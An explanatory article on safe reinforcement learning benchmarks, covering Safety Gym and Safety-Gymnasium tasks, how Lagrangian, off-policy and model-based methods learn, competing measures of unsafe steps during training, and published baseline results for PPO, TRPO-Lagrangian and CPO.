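# Model-based and model-free safe reinforcement learning on Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe: unsafe steps in training, sample efficiency and final return

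## The safe learning problem, the test suites and the two families of methods

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that controls a robot or some other system, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the return (the sum of rewards over an episode). Some errors can injure people or break equipment. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train agents that rarely make such errors, ideally during training as well as afterwards.

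Safe reinforcement learning methods fall into two families. Model-free methods learn only from interacting with the environment. Model-based methods also learn to predict how the environment will respond, and use the predictions to choose actions or generate training data. Because a model-based agent can learn from predicted collisions, it should need fewer actual ones. Researchers have tested this expectation mostly on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium.

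### The constrained problem

In 2019 three researchers at OpenAI, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the field should settle on one formulation, constrained reinforcement learning. It rests on the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. The environment returns two numbers at every step, a reward r_t and a cost c_t, and the agent has to solve

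maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ r_t]  subject to  J_c(π) = E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

where π is the policy, E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and d is the cost limit, which the designer chooses. In Safety Gym the cost is 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on any other, so J_c is the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode, or episodic cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 in their experiments, which leaves room for one unsafe step in forty. A policy at or under the limit is feasible.

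The limit applies only to the average cost per episode. A policy with 50 unsafe steps in every second episode and none in the others meets d = 25 exactly. The framework allows stricter constraints, such as a cap on the probability of a very costly episode or a separate limit for each state, but Safety Gym uses the average. The formula also does not restrict training, so a method could take a million unsafe steps before reaching a feasible policy and still solve the problem as written. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and therefore recommend that researchers also add up the cost over the whole training run.

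Ray and colleagues give two objections to the simpler approach of folding the cost into the reward as a fixed penalty for each unsafe step. First, nobody can compute in advance which penalty will produce the safety level they want. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. Second, a penalty that gives a safe policy at the end of training does not guarantee safety during training. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the first objection with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Safety requirements also usually have a point past which reducing the cost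 further brings no useful gain, and a cost limit can mark that point while a weighted sum of objectives cannot.

Critics reply that a cost function is as easy to get wrong as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem. Ray and colleagues answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human data also work for costs. They also conjecture that a learned prohibition, such as one on hitting people, will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward for assembling a particular product. The dispute does not arise in a benchmark, because the simulator supplies the cost.

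### Safety Gym

Safety Gym runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator. A robot has to complete a task in a cluttered arena, and the costs come from the clutter.

There are three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator that turns it and another that drives it forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling third, so even driving straight requires coordinating both motors. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it has to learn to walk before it can do any task. Each robot can be given three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a marked circle, and a new circle appears somewhere else each time it arrives. In Button, it presses the highlighted one of several buttons. In Push, it moves a box into the goal circle. The benchmark versions give a bonus for each completion and a small reward at every step for progress.

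Five kinds of element can produce a cost:

| Element | What it is | When a step costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground with no physical body | The robot is inside it |
| Vase | A small movable block that stands for a fragile object | The robot touches or moves it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | The robot touches it |
| Button | A target in the Button task | The robot presses the wrong one |
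| Gremlin | An object that moves by itself | The robot touches it |

The cost at each step is 1 if the agent violates any safety constraint and 0 otherwise. Touching a vase while standing in a hazard therefore still gives a cost of 1 for that step, and a hard collision gives the same cost as a light one.

Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, so researchers can use it to check that an algorithm can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some, and level 2 is dense with them. For example, according to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, the Goal task has 8 hazards and 1 vase at level 1, where hitting the vase doesn't count as unsafe, and 10 hazards and 10 vases at level 2, where contact with any of them does. In the same suite, the Push task has 2 hazards and 1 pillar at level 1 and 4 of each at level 2. Three robots, three tasks and the two upper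 levels make 18 constrained environments.

Training on all 18 with several seeds (independent runs with different randomness) takes a lot of computing, so Ray and colleagues also recommended a subset, SG6, for researchers with less computing power. SG6 contains PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1. Every robot, task and level appears at least once, but four of the six use Point, the easiest robot to steer, four use the Goal task, and only one is at level 2.

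The simulator draws a new layout at the start of every episode, so the policy can't memorise one safe route and has to react to its sensor readings. The main sensor, pseudo-lidar, divides the circle around the robot into equal angular bins and gives each bin a value that depends on the distance to an object in that direction. Each kind of object has its own set of bins, so the hazard lidar never registers a vase. Real lidar traces rays, so a near object blocks the view of a far one. Pseudo-lidar instead loops over all objects of a kind and records those within range, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects*, so no object hides another. The original code also spreads a little of each bin's signal into neighbouring bins, according to the project's readme, reproduced in the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. Without this, a tiny movement of the robot could make an object jump from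 one bin to the next.

### One episode of PointGoal1

The *Goal* page of the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, the successor suite, describes PointGoal1, the first environment in SG6. At the start, the simulator places the robot, the goal, 8 hazards and one vase at random in a square three units wide. The robot receives 60 numbers and no map. Twelve of the numbers come from its motion sensors (accelerometer, velocimeter, gyroscope and magnetometer, three readings each), and 48 come from three 16-bin lidars, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vase. Each bin covers 22.5 degrees and reaches three units, so a robot at the centre of the square can detect everything in it.

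The policy answers with two numbers between −1 and 1, one for driving and one for turning. The simulator moves the robot and returns a reward:

r_t = (D_last − D_now) β

D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal before and after the step, and β is a scaling constant. The reward is positive when the agent moves closer to the goal and negative when it moves away.

Suppose a circular hazard lies between the robot and the goal. The robot can drive straight through it and still collect reward, but each step inside incurs a cost of 1. If a crossing takes 13 steps, two crossings incur a cost of 26, which exceeds the episode limit of 25. The robot can instead go around. The detour loses no reward on that goal, because the rewards on the way add up to β times the distance closed whichever route the robot takes, but it takes longer. When the robot reaches the goal, it collects a bonus and the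 goal jumps to a new place, while the hazards stay where they are. This repeats until step 1,000, so a cautious robot reaches fewer goals and earns a lower return. A robot that learned to skirt hazards closely at full speed would lose very little return.

Hitting the vase costs nothing at level 1, though it can slow the robot down.

### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, a connector between Python and the MuJoCo simulator that was no longer supported after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on MuJoCo's own Python bindings. It keeps the old robots, tasks and levels, and its step function returns the cost separately from the reward, according to the package description. It also changes the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop the two robots from oscillating. PointGoal1 therefore differs slightly between the two suites,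 and returns from the two are not exactly comparable.

Safety-Gymnasium adds two robots: Racecar, which steers like a real car, and Ant, a second four-legged robot. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for running round a circle that lies partly outside the permitted zone. The velocity tasks use standard simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, reward them for moving fast, and give a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit. These tasks have no obstacles or layout, and the cost depends only on the robot's own motion, so they are a rather different test from steering between hazards. The vision tasks replace lidar with camera images, with or without depth, in scenes such as a building site and a race track. Ji and colleagues also built tasks for several agents at once and for a pair of robotic hands.

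Safety-Gymnasium came with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, all model-free and on-policy (a term explained below). Comparing the two families requires a broader library, such as OmniSafe, which comes from the same group at Peking University and runs on Safety-Gymnasium's environments. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wrote OmniSafe because the code that OpenAI had released with Safety Gym covered only four algorithms and relied on an obsolete version of its software framework. OmniSafe offers on-policy, off-policy and model-based methods, as well as offline methods, which learn from a fixed data set, through a common interface.

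### How an on-policy Lagrangian method learns

The usual model-free baselines on these suites are PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. Each takes a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), and adds a weight λ on the cost. Formally they seek

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of  J_r(θ) − λ (J_c(θ) − d)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. In practice training runs in a loop:

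1. The current policy drives the robot for a batch of environment steps. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps, or thirty episodes, for Point and Car.
2. Two neural networks, the critics, help estimate how much more reward and how much more cost each action led to than the policy's usual behaviour would have.
3. The optimiser makes actions with a high reward estimate, less λ times the cost estimate, more likely. PPO and TRPO keep this change small, because the batch describes only the policy that produced it.
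4. λ goes up if the average episodic cost was over d and down if it was under, though never below zero.
5. The program discards the batch and starts again with the new policy.

λ does the job of the adjustable collision fine. It has to start somewhere, and in SafePO it starts at 0.001, close to nothing. The first updates therefore teach the robot to chase goals with hardly any regard for hazards, and λ climbs only after the unsafe steps have happened. Ji and colleagues describe the trade-offs: a higher starting value makes early exploration safer but can keep the robot from learning the task, and a fast-moving λ makes the cost swing above and below the limit.

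A more basic reason to expect many unsafe steps is that once the program has discarded the batches with collisions in them, the policy and the critics can learn about collisions only from new ones. Ray and colleagues thought such methods fundamentally limited, because they "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", and singled out methods with memory and methods with models as the interesting alternatives. Long training makes this worse. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, and a run exactly at the limit in every episode would still collect 250,000 unsafe steps. A method that learned the task in a tenth of the time at the same cost per episode would collect a tenth as many.

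### How an off-policy method learns

Off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 store every environment step in a replay buffer as a record of the observation, action, reward, cost and next observation. Every few steps, they update their critics on a random sample of these records. The reward critic learns to estimate an action's value as the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the current policy's next action, and a second critic does the same for cost. Because the next action comes from the current policy, records collected by much older policies remain usable. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high value on the reward critic minus λ times the cost critic.

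These methods can thus reuse one collision in hundreds of updates. They usually need far fewer environment steps than on-policy methods, so by the arithmetic above they should also take fewer unsafe steps.

The critics can be unreliable, though, because each learns partly from its own estimates, so its mistakes feed back into it. If the cost critic rates an action as safer than it is, the policy drifts towards that action, and only real collisions will correct the estimate. The cost limit also has to be converted to a discounted value. With the common discount factor of 0.99, a steady 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 gives a discounted cost of about 2.5, so comparing the critic's output directly with a limit of 25 makes the limit ten times too loose.

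### How a model-based method learns

A model-based method trains a predictor on its stored experience. Given an observation and an action, the predictor estimates the next observation, the reward and, usually, the cost. There are two common ways to use these predictions to choose actions.

The first way is planning. Before each real step, the program generates many candidate action sequences, runs each through the predictor, drops those with too much predicted cost, and carries out only the first action of the best one left. It then plans again from the robot's new position. The second way is imagined training, in which a policy acts inside the predictor and an ordinary model-free update, often with a λ, trains it on the imagined episodes. Imagined collisions do not count as unsafe steps. For camera images, researchers generally use a latent world model, which predicts in a compressed internal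 state instead of pixel by pixel.

A good predictor could move most of the trial and error out of the real environment. But it still has to learn from real data what entering a hazard looks like, and its errors compound the further ahead it predicts. Planning and policy training both search for actions that score well, so they tend to find the places where the predictor is wrongly optimistic. A common defence is to train an ensemble of predictors and treat their disagreement as a warning or as extra cost.

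Safety Gym changes the layout every episode, so the predictor cannot learn where the hazards are and has to learn how lidar readings, each covering 22.5 degrees, shift as the robot moves. Planners also look only a short way ahead. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, a 15-step plan is allowed 0.375 of an unsafe step, so in practice a planner that stays within the budget has to avoid nearly every collision it predicts.

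The 2023 OmniSafe paper listed model-based methods of both kinds, but the library's current list, *Supported Algorithms*, has four model-based entries (SafeLOOP, CCEPETS, RCEPETS and CAPPETS) and no longer includes the two that the paper classed as imagined training. The model-based methods also have their own wrapper around the environments. According to OmniSafe's documentation page *Safety Gymnasium Environment*, the wrapper's lidar setting is off by default, so the two families learn from different observations unless an experimenter turns it on.

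## How unsafe steps, speed of learning and return are measured

The simulator determines which steps are unsafe, but researchers choose how to total them. A method that trains for one million steps can look safer or more dangerous than one that trains for ten million, depending on that choice.

### The six measures

In the formulas below, N is the number of environment steps in the training run, c_t is the cost at step t, and π_i is the policy used in training episode i. J_r, J_c and d are the return, the episodic cost and the cost limit, as before.

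| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Final return | J_r of the last policy |
| Final episodic cost | J_c of the last policy |
| Total unsafe steps | U = Σ c_t over all N steps |
| Cost rate | ρ_c = U / N |
| Cost in excess of the limit | X = Σ max(0, J_c(π_i) − d) over all training episodes i |
| Steps to feasibility | The smallest n for which every policy after step n has J_c ≤ d |

Final return and final episodic cost describe the policy that training produces. Total unsafe steps, cost rate and excess measure unsafe behavior during training. Steps to feasibility measures learning speed. Researchers have to estimate J_r and J_c from a sample of episodes.

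Before Safety Gym, there was little agreement on how to judge safety during training. According to Ray and colleagues, some teams compared learning curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes in cost, while others counted how often the agent entered an unwanted state. Ray and colleagues preferred counting because they wanted to measure regret, the total cost incurred during learning, over everything the agent did and not only in separate test episodes.

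### Why Ray and colleagues chose cost rate

The Safety Gym paper reports final return, final episodic cost and cost rate (ρ_c), the average cost per step over all of training. It calls the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and defends it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per training step. Cost rate is easier to interpret than a raw total and allows comparison between runs of different lengths. If an episode lasts T steps and the limit on episodic cost is d, the average training episode stayed within the limit exactly when ρ_c T ≤ d. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the threshold is a cost rate of 0.025.

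When two runs have the same length, cost rate and total unsafe steps always rank them the same way, because the totals are divided by the same N. The choice between the two measures matters only when the lengths differ. Suppose run A trains for 10 million steps and run B for 1 million, each at a constant episodic cost, with a limit of 25:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 10 million | 1 million |
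| Episodes | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodic cost | 25 | 50 |
| Total unsafe steps | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Excess over the limit | 0 | 25,000 |

Run B takes a fifth as many unsafe steps in total as Run A. Run A has half the cost rate of Run B and, unlike Run B, no excess. Run B is the better choice for someone who pays for a repair after every collision, and Run A is better for someone who is allowed 25 unsafe steps an episode and penalised for going over.

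If run B continues for another 9 million steps at exactly the limit, its total rises from 50,000 to 275,000 unsafe steps and its excess stays at 25,000, but its cost rate falls from 0.05 to 0.0275. By cost rate, the run looks almost twice as safe, even though it now has more than five times as many unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that when runs have very different lengths, a long run can "average away" its bad beginning. This affects comparisons between model-based and model-free methods, because model-based experiments tend to stop after far fewer steps, so early mistakes make up a larger share of the run.

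They concede a second flaw, which is that a run can have the same cost rate as A even when half of its policies are at twice the limit. Suppose a run is as long as A, and half of its policies have an episodic cost of 0 and the other half a cost of 50. Its cost rate is 0.025, the same as A's. Excess does differ between the two runs, because this one has 5,000 episodes at 25 over the limit, which add up to 125,000.

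### Cost in excess of the limit

Such oscillation is common in practice. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that costs oscillated or overshot in most of the Safety Gym environments where they ran the standard Lagrangian method. This happens because λ adds up past excess cost, so it is still low when the cost rises sharply and still high after the cost has fallen. Control engineers call this kind of update integral control. Stooke and colleagues added a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to a rising cost.

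To capture oscillation, they summed the excess over the limit across all the policies in a run, and plotted final return against this sum. On DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, they tried a wide range of speeds for λ and averaged four runs for each setting. With the standard method, a faster λ damped the oscillations but eventually lowered the return. Adding the proportional term gave combinations of high return and low excess that the standard method did not reach at any speed.

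Their sum has one entry per policy update, while the formula in the table above has one per episode. If run B updates its policy every 30,000 steps, its excess is about 830 by their method instead of 25,000. These totals are therefore comparable only between runs that update equally often.

Researchers disagree over whether an unsafe step below the limit should count. Ray and colleagues say it should, and reject excess as the main measure, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. Stooke and colleagues reply, in effect, that designers may already have built a safety margin into the limit and may accept some violations in exchange for reward. (Achiam co-wrote both papers.) Excess is a sensible measure if the limit is the amount of harm somebody has agreed to tolerate. In Safety Gym, however, the researchers picked the limit, and a run with no excess can still contain many unsafe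 steps. For the benchmark, then, total unsafe steps seems the better measure to report alongside cost rate, with excess as a check for oscillation.

### Normalised scores and the ranking rule

Returns and costs differ so much between environments that their raw averages mean little. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each result by what unconstrained PPO, which ignores the cost altogether, achieves in the same environment:

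- normalised return = J_r / J_r(PPO)
- normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(ε, J_c(PPO) − d), with ε = 10⁻⁶
- normalised cost rate = ρ_c / ρ_c(PPO)

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" normalizes each algorithm's scores against those of unconstrained PPO. It averages PPO's return and episodic cost over the last five epochs of training to reduce noise, and takes PPO's cost rate from the final epoch. It then averages the normalized scores over environments and seeds.

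Suppose the cost limit is 25. PPO ends with a return of 20, an episodic cost of 60 and a cost rate of 0.06, and a constrained method ends with 10, 32 and 0.03. Relative to PPO, the constrained method scores 10/20 = 0.5 on return, (32 − 25)/(60 − 25) = 0.2 on violation and 0.03/0.06 = 0.5 on cost rate. A violation score of 0 means the policy is within the cost limit, and a score of 1 means it is as far over the limit as PPO, which ignores safety.

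The normalised cost rate is harder to read because the score at the limit changes with the environment. A run exactly at the limit of 0.025 scores 0.42 in this example, but would score 0.125 in a denser environment where PPO's cost rate was 0.2. The violation score would also be hard to interpret if PPO itself met the limit, because the denominator would fall to one millionth and even a tiny excess would produce a very large score.

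Ray and colleagues then rank training runs by two rules:

1. Every agent that fails the constraint is worse than every agent that meets it.
2. Between two feasible agents with the same number of environment steps, one dominates the other if it is better on return or on cost rate and at least as good on the other measure.

Under the feasibility rule, an agent just over the cost limit, with a return of 20 and an episodic cost of 26, ranks below an agent that hardly moves and earns nothing. The rule treats the constraint as a requirement that a higher return can't offset, but when the cost estimate is noisy, the ranking can depend on luck. For averages over many environments, Ray and colleagues relax the rule and ask for a violation of zero or "within noise of zero". They also say that other rules will suit other situations.

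The dominance rule often cannot rank two agents. If both are feasible, but one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, neither dominates. Run A ranks above run B, whatever return B earned, because A is feasible and B is not. If B had also ended with a feasible policy, the rules could not have ranked the two, because the runs have different lengths. A fair test of a short model-based run therefore has to compare it with the model-free method at the same number of steps, or state separately how much longer the other run took.

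### Why steps to feasibility has no standard definition

The table uses one of several definitions, counting steps until the cost falls below the limit and stays there. Suppose the limit is 25 and the episodic cost starts at 60, dips below the limit after 2 million steps, climbs back to 40 and settles below the limit after 6 million. Counting to the first crossing gives 2 million steps, while counting to the lasting one gives 6 million. Using the first crossing can also make a method that has learned nothing look good, because a robot that barely moves may meet the limit from the start.

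The lasting crossing, the point after which a run's cost stays within the limit, is hard to measure for Lagrangian methods. Because λ rises and falls with the cost, even a well-behaved run ends up hovering around the limit, and sampling noise lifts many of the measured averages above it. Strictly speaking, such a run never stays feasible. Researchers can average the curve over a window or allow a tolerance, but a wide window delays the measured crossing and smooths out short spikes, while a generous tolerance makes the crossing earlier.

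The number also depends on which episodes count. Training episodes include the random variation that the agent adds to explore, which researchers often switch off for test episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety during learning as requiring every policy the method selects for execution to have an expected cost within the limit, which would make steps to feasibility zero. However, its plots show cost averaged over a finite number of separate evaluation episodes, and an individual episode may still exceed the limit. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes separate sets of metrics for training and testing, arguing that each reveals details the other misses.

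Most researchers plot learning curves with the limit as a dashed line and leave readers to judge when the cost has settled. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) instead reports "convergence steps", the point after which the return varies by less than a set threshold within a window, provided that the policy there meets the constraint. This measures when learning ends rather than when the policy becomes safe, so a method that meets the constraint early but keeps improving its return will score badly. The paper also reports a violation ratio, the share of policy updates near the limit that break it, with a soft margin because the cost is only an estimate. Its experiments use tasks in Brax, a different simulator, so its values for these measures don't carry over to Safety Gym.

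*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) counts the episodes that broke the limit in a pendulum task and plots cost rate on Safety Gym. Its method, Simmer, starts training with a strict limit and loosens it, in Safety Gym from 10 to 25 in increments of 5. It also tells the policy how much of its safety budget remains. Added to the controller of Stooke and colleagues, Simmer reached about the same return on the Point and Car tasks but generally had a lower cost rate, so comparing final return alone would not have shown the difference. It learned more slowly because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies. The paper also reports that an initial burst of violations is inevitable with this model-free approach, though a lower starting limit makes the burst smaller.

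### Runs of consecutive unsafe steps

All the measures so far ignore the order in which unsafe steps occur. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard for one step on 50 occasions gets the same total as a robot that sits inside one for 50 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long stay is worse. It does more harm, and it teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies. Their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), scores the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps:

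MCC(D) = max over episodes τ in D of (longest unsafe run in τ / length of τ)

EMCC = average of MCC(D) over rollouts D

A rollout is the batch of episodes an agent collects between updates. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training, so that safe behavior late in training cannot hide unsafe behavior early on, and average only the worst tenth of the rollouts. A score of 0.3 on a 1,000-step episode corresponds to 300 unsafe steps in a row.

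They tested five model-free algorithms with three seeds each. Two were on-policy: TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which calculates a fresh penalty on the cost at every update. The other three were variants of SAC, including WCSAC, which constrains the costliest episodes instead of the average one. The tasks were three from Safety-Gymnasium, with a limit of 25, and Circle2D, a small environment of their own. In Circle2D, the reward draws the agent towards the centre of a forbidden circle, episodes last at most 50 steps and the limit is 5. Some of the results:

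| Task | Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC in each third of training | Final episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 8.28 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 | 9.00 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.39 | 27.07 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.06 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.10 | 57.07 |

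CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate on Circle2D, but in the last third of training WCSAC's worst stretches of unsafe steps were two and a half times as long as CPO's. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. However, CPO's final policy exceeded the cost limit, while WCSAC's incurred almost no cost, so WCSAC would rank first under Ray and colleagues' rule.

PointGoal1, a standard task, shows a similar contrast. The two algorithms had nearly equal cost rates, but TRPO-Lagrangian's score corresponds to about 340 consecutive unsafe steps in its worst rollouts, compared with about 100 for SAC-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian's final return was −1.57 and SAC-Lagrangian's was 25.73. The TRPO-Lagrangian robot probably stalled inside hazards while the SAC-Lagrangian robot cut across them on its way to the goal, a difference that cost rate does not capture.

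Part of the gap may come from the metric, however. Eckel and colleagues collected ten episodes per rollout for the on-policy algorithms (twenty in one task) and one for the SAC variants. MCC takes the worst episode in each rollout, so it uses the worst of ten for the on-policy algorithms and the only episode for the SAC variants. This puts TRPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage on PointGoal1. It makes the Circle2D result stronger, since CPO had the lower score despite the same disadvantage.

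EMCC is also meant to correct for episodes that end early. In the Hopper velocity task, an agent that falls over quickly has little time to incur cost, so its episodic cost is low. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episodic cost than SAC-LB, another SAC variant, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher (0.85 against 0.76). That difference is small for three seeds, and in the last third the order reversed, with an EMCC of 0.24 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.90 for SAC-LB.

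A low EMCC doesn't always mean safe exploration. On the upper three levels of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest scores late in training because it had learned to take the shortest route through the forbidden circle. Nine unsafe steps in a 50-step episode give a score of only 0.18, although the limit was 5. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading EMCC together with the episodic cost, because a low, steady score with a cost that stays over the limit means that the agent has settled on an unsafe policy. The metric also uses duration as a proxy for severity, which suits hazards better than collisions, where a single step of contact can do the damage.

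## What the suite makers' baselines show about model-free methods

The teams that built the test suites also ran the first broad comparisons on them, almost entirely with on-policy model-free algorithms. A model-based method has to beat these results to be worth the extra effort of learning a model.

### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments. PPO and TRPO optimized only the reward, while PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO optimized it with episodic cost limited to 25. Each run lasted 10 million environment steps for Point and Car, in batches of 30,000, and 100 million for Doggo, in batches of 60,000. With three seeds for each algorithm in each environment, the study totaled 10.8 billion steps.

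The table gives their scores at the end of training, averaged over the 18 environments. PPO scores 1 on every measure by definition.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Both Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian's final policies went over it by about 2% as much as PPO's did (a violation score of 0.018). Both methods took roughly a quarter as many unsafe steps in training as PPO, but gave up most of the return. TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return of the two, and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

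CPO kept more than three quarters of PPO's return but stayed well over the limit, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods under the rule that feasibility comes first. This surprised Ray and colleagues because the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, which Achiam also co-wrote, had reported the opposite. They attributed the failure to approximation errors and inferred that Safety Gym is harder than earlier CPO test tasks. Their version also left out a learned failure predictor that the original had used to shape the cost.

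The explanation is plausible given how the two kinds of method work. At each update, CPO uses the latest batch to estimate how a small policy change would alter the cost, then picks the best change that the estimate puts within the limit. If the estimate is wrong, the new policy can exceed the limit. A Lagrangian method's estimates are equally poor, but λ keeps rising while the measured cost is too high, which increases the penalty until the cost comes down.

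The averages hide large differences between robots and levels. In the next table each cell gives normalised return, with violation in brackets.

| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 (0.054) | 0.565 (0.014) | 1.005 (0.353) |
| Car | 0.373 (0.004) | 0.374 (0.022) | 0.794 (0.361) |
| Doggo | 0.0 (0.021) | 0.054 (0.019) | 0.552 (1.065) |
| All level 1 | 0.354 (0.034) | 0.509 (0.024) | 0.946 (0.757) |
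| All level 2 | 0.126 (0.019) | 0.153 (0.013) | 0.621 (0.428) |

On Doggo, the Lagrangian methods satisfied the constraint but learned almost nothing else. Excluding Doggo raises their average returns from 0.24 and 0.33 to 0.36 and 0.47. PPO and TRPO learned to walk and earned high returns, so the robot wasn't too hard for this kind of algorithm. Ray and colleagues concluded that constrained methods struggle to learn safe locomotion but did not settle why. One likely reason is that a robot that hardly moves nearly always satisfies the constraint. If Doggo stumbles into hazards before it has learned to collect any reward, λ rises and standing still becomes the better policy.

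The Doggo runs were ten times as long as the others, so even a run exactly at the limit would include 2.5 million unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warned that their results aren't the best each class of algorithm could achieve. Their scores are therefore a starting point for comparison, and a weak one if a later method beats them only through better tuning.

### Why on-policy learning is expensive in unsafe steps

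With batches of 30 episodes, a Point or Car run has only about 333 updates, and λ changes once per update. If the robot takes 50 unsafe steps per episode, it takes 1,500 between one change of λ and the next.

The published settings of SafePO, the library that came with Safety-Gymnasium, allow a rough estimate of how long the early phase lasts. λ starts at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035, and each batch is 20,000 steps. The optimiser, Adam, changes a parameter by about the learning rate at each update as long as the error keeps the same sign, so λ needs about 29 updates to reach 1, where one unit of cost weighs as much as one unit of reward. Those updates take 580,000 environment steps, or 580 episodes. At 50 unsafe steps per episode, the robot would take 29,000 unsafe steps in that time.

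SafePO's PPO methods make up to 40 passes over each batch before discarding it, so they reuse the data from each collision to some extent. But as the policy improves and enters hazards less often, the algorithm can run short of hazard examples to learn from.

Ray and colleagues' 2019 claim that such methods are fundamentally limited was a conjecture. All five of their algorithms were on-policy and model-free, so they had no runs of methods with a memory or a model for comparison. They also set a demanding standard, under which a new method should improve both return and cost rate and still end with a feasible policy.

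The two remedies they conjecture, memory and models, need separate tests. A model-based method usually has a replay buffer too, because it trains its predictor on stored experience. If it beats PPO-Lagrangian, the gain may come from reusing old data, from predicting the future, or from both. An off-policy model-free method reuses old data without a predictor. Its advantage over PPO-Lagrangian shows how much reuse helps, and any further advantage of the model-based method shows how much the model adds.

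### The Safety-Gymnasium results

Four years later, Ji and colleagues ran nine on-policy algorithms, PPO and eight constrained ones, on 40 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, again with a cost limit of 25. Their tables give the return and episodic cost of trained policies, but not the number of unsafe steps during training. The next table shows some of their results, with return first and episodic cost second.

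| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.32 / 48.20 | 12.46 / 37.62 | 18.99 / 22.87 | 20.52 / 27.44 |
| CarGoal1 | 32.57 / 58.91 | 14.57 / 9.84 | 27.49 / 27.28 | 26.23 / 40.71 |
| CarGoal2 | 31.59 / 215.74 | 0.59 / 16.81 | 3.27 / 47.18 | 3.55 / 32.63 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 43.10 / 57.10 | 2.00 / 0.00 | 7.88 / 17.25 | 12.73 / 12.40 |
| DoggoGoal2 | 42.04 / 123.30 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
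| DoggoCircle1 | 41.61 / 828.50 | 32.03 / 11.50 | 27.86 / 34.20 | 27.65 / 30.55 |

The results broadly match those from 2019. PPO reaches high returns by ignoring the hazards, while constrained methods lose part of that return on level 1 and nearly all of it on level 2. On CarGoal2, PPO's return was 31.59, and no constrained algorithm exceeded 3.55. On DoggoGoal2, none of the eight exceeded 0.28.

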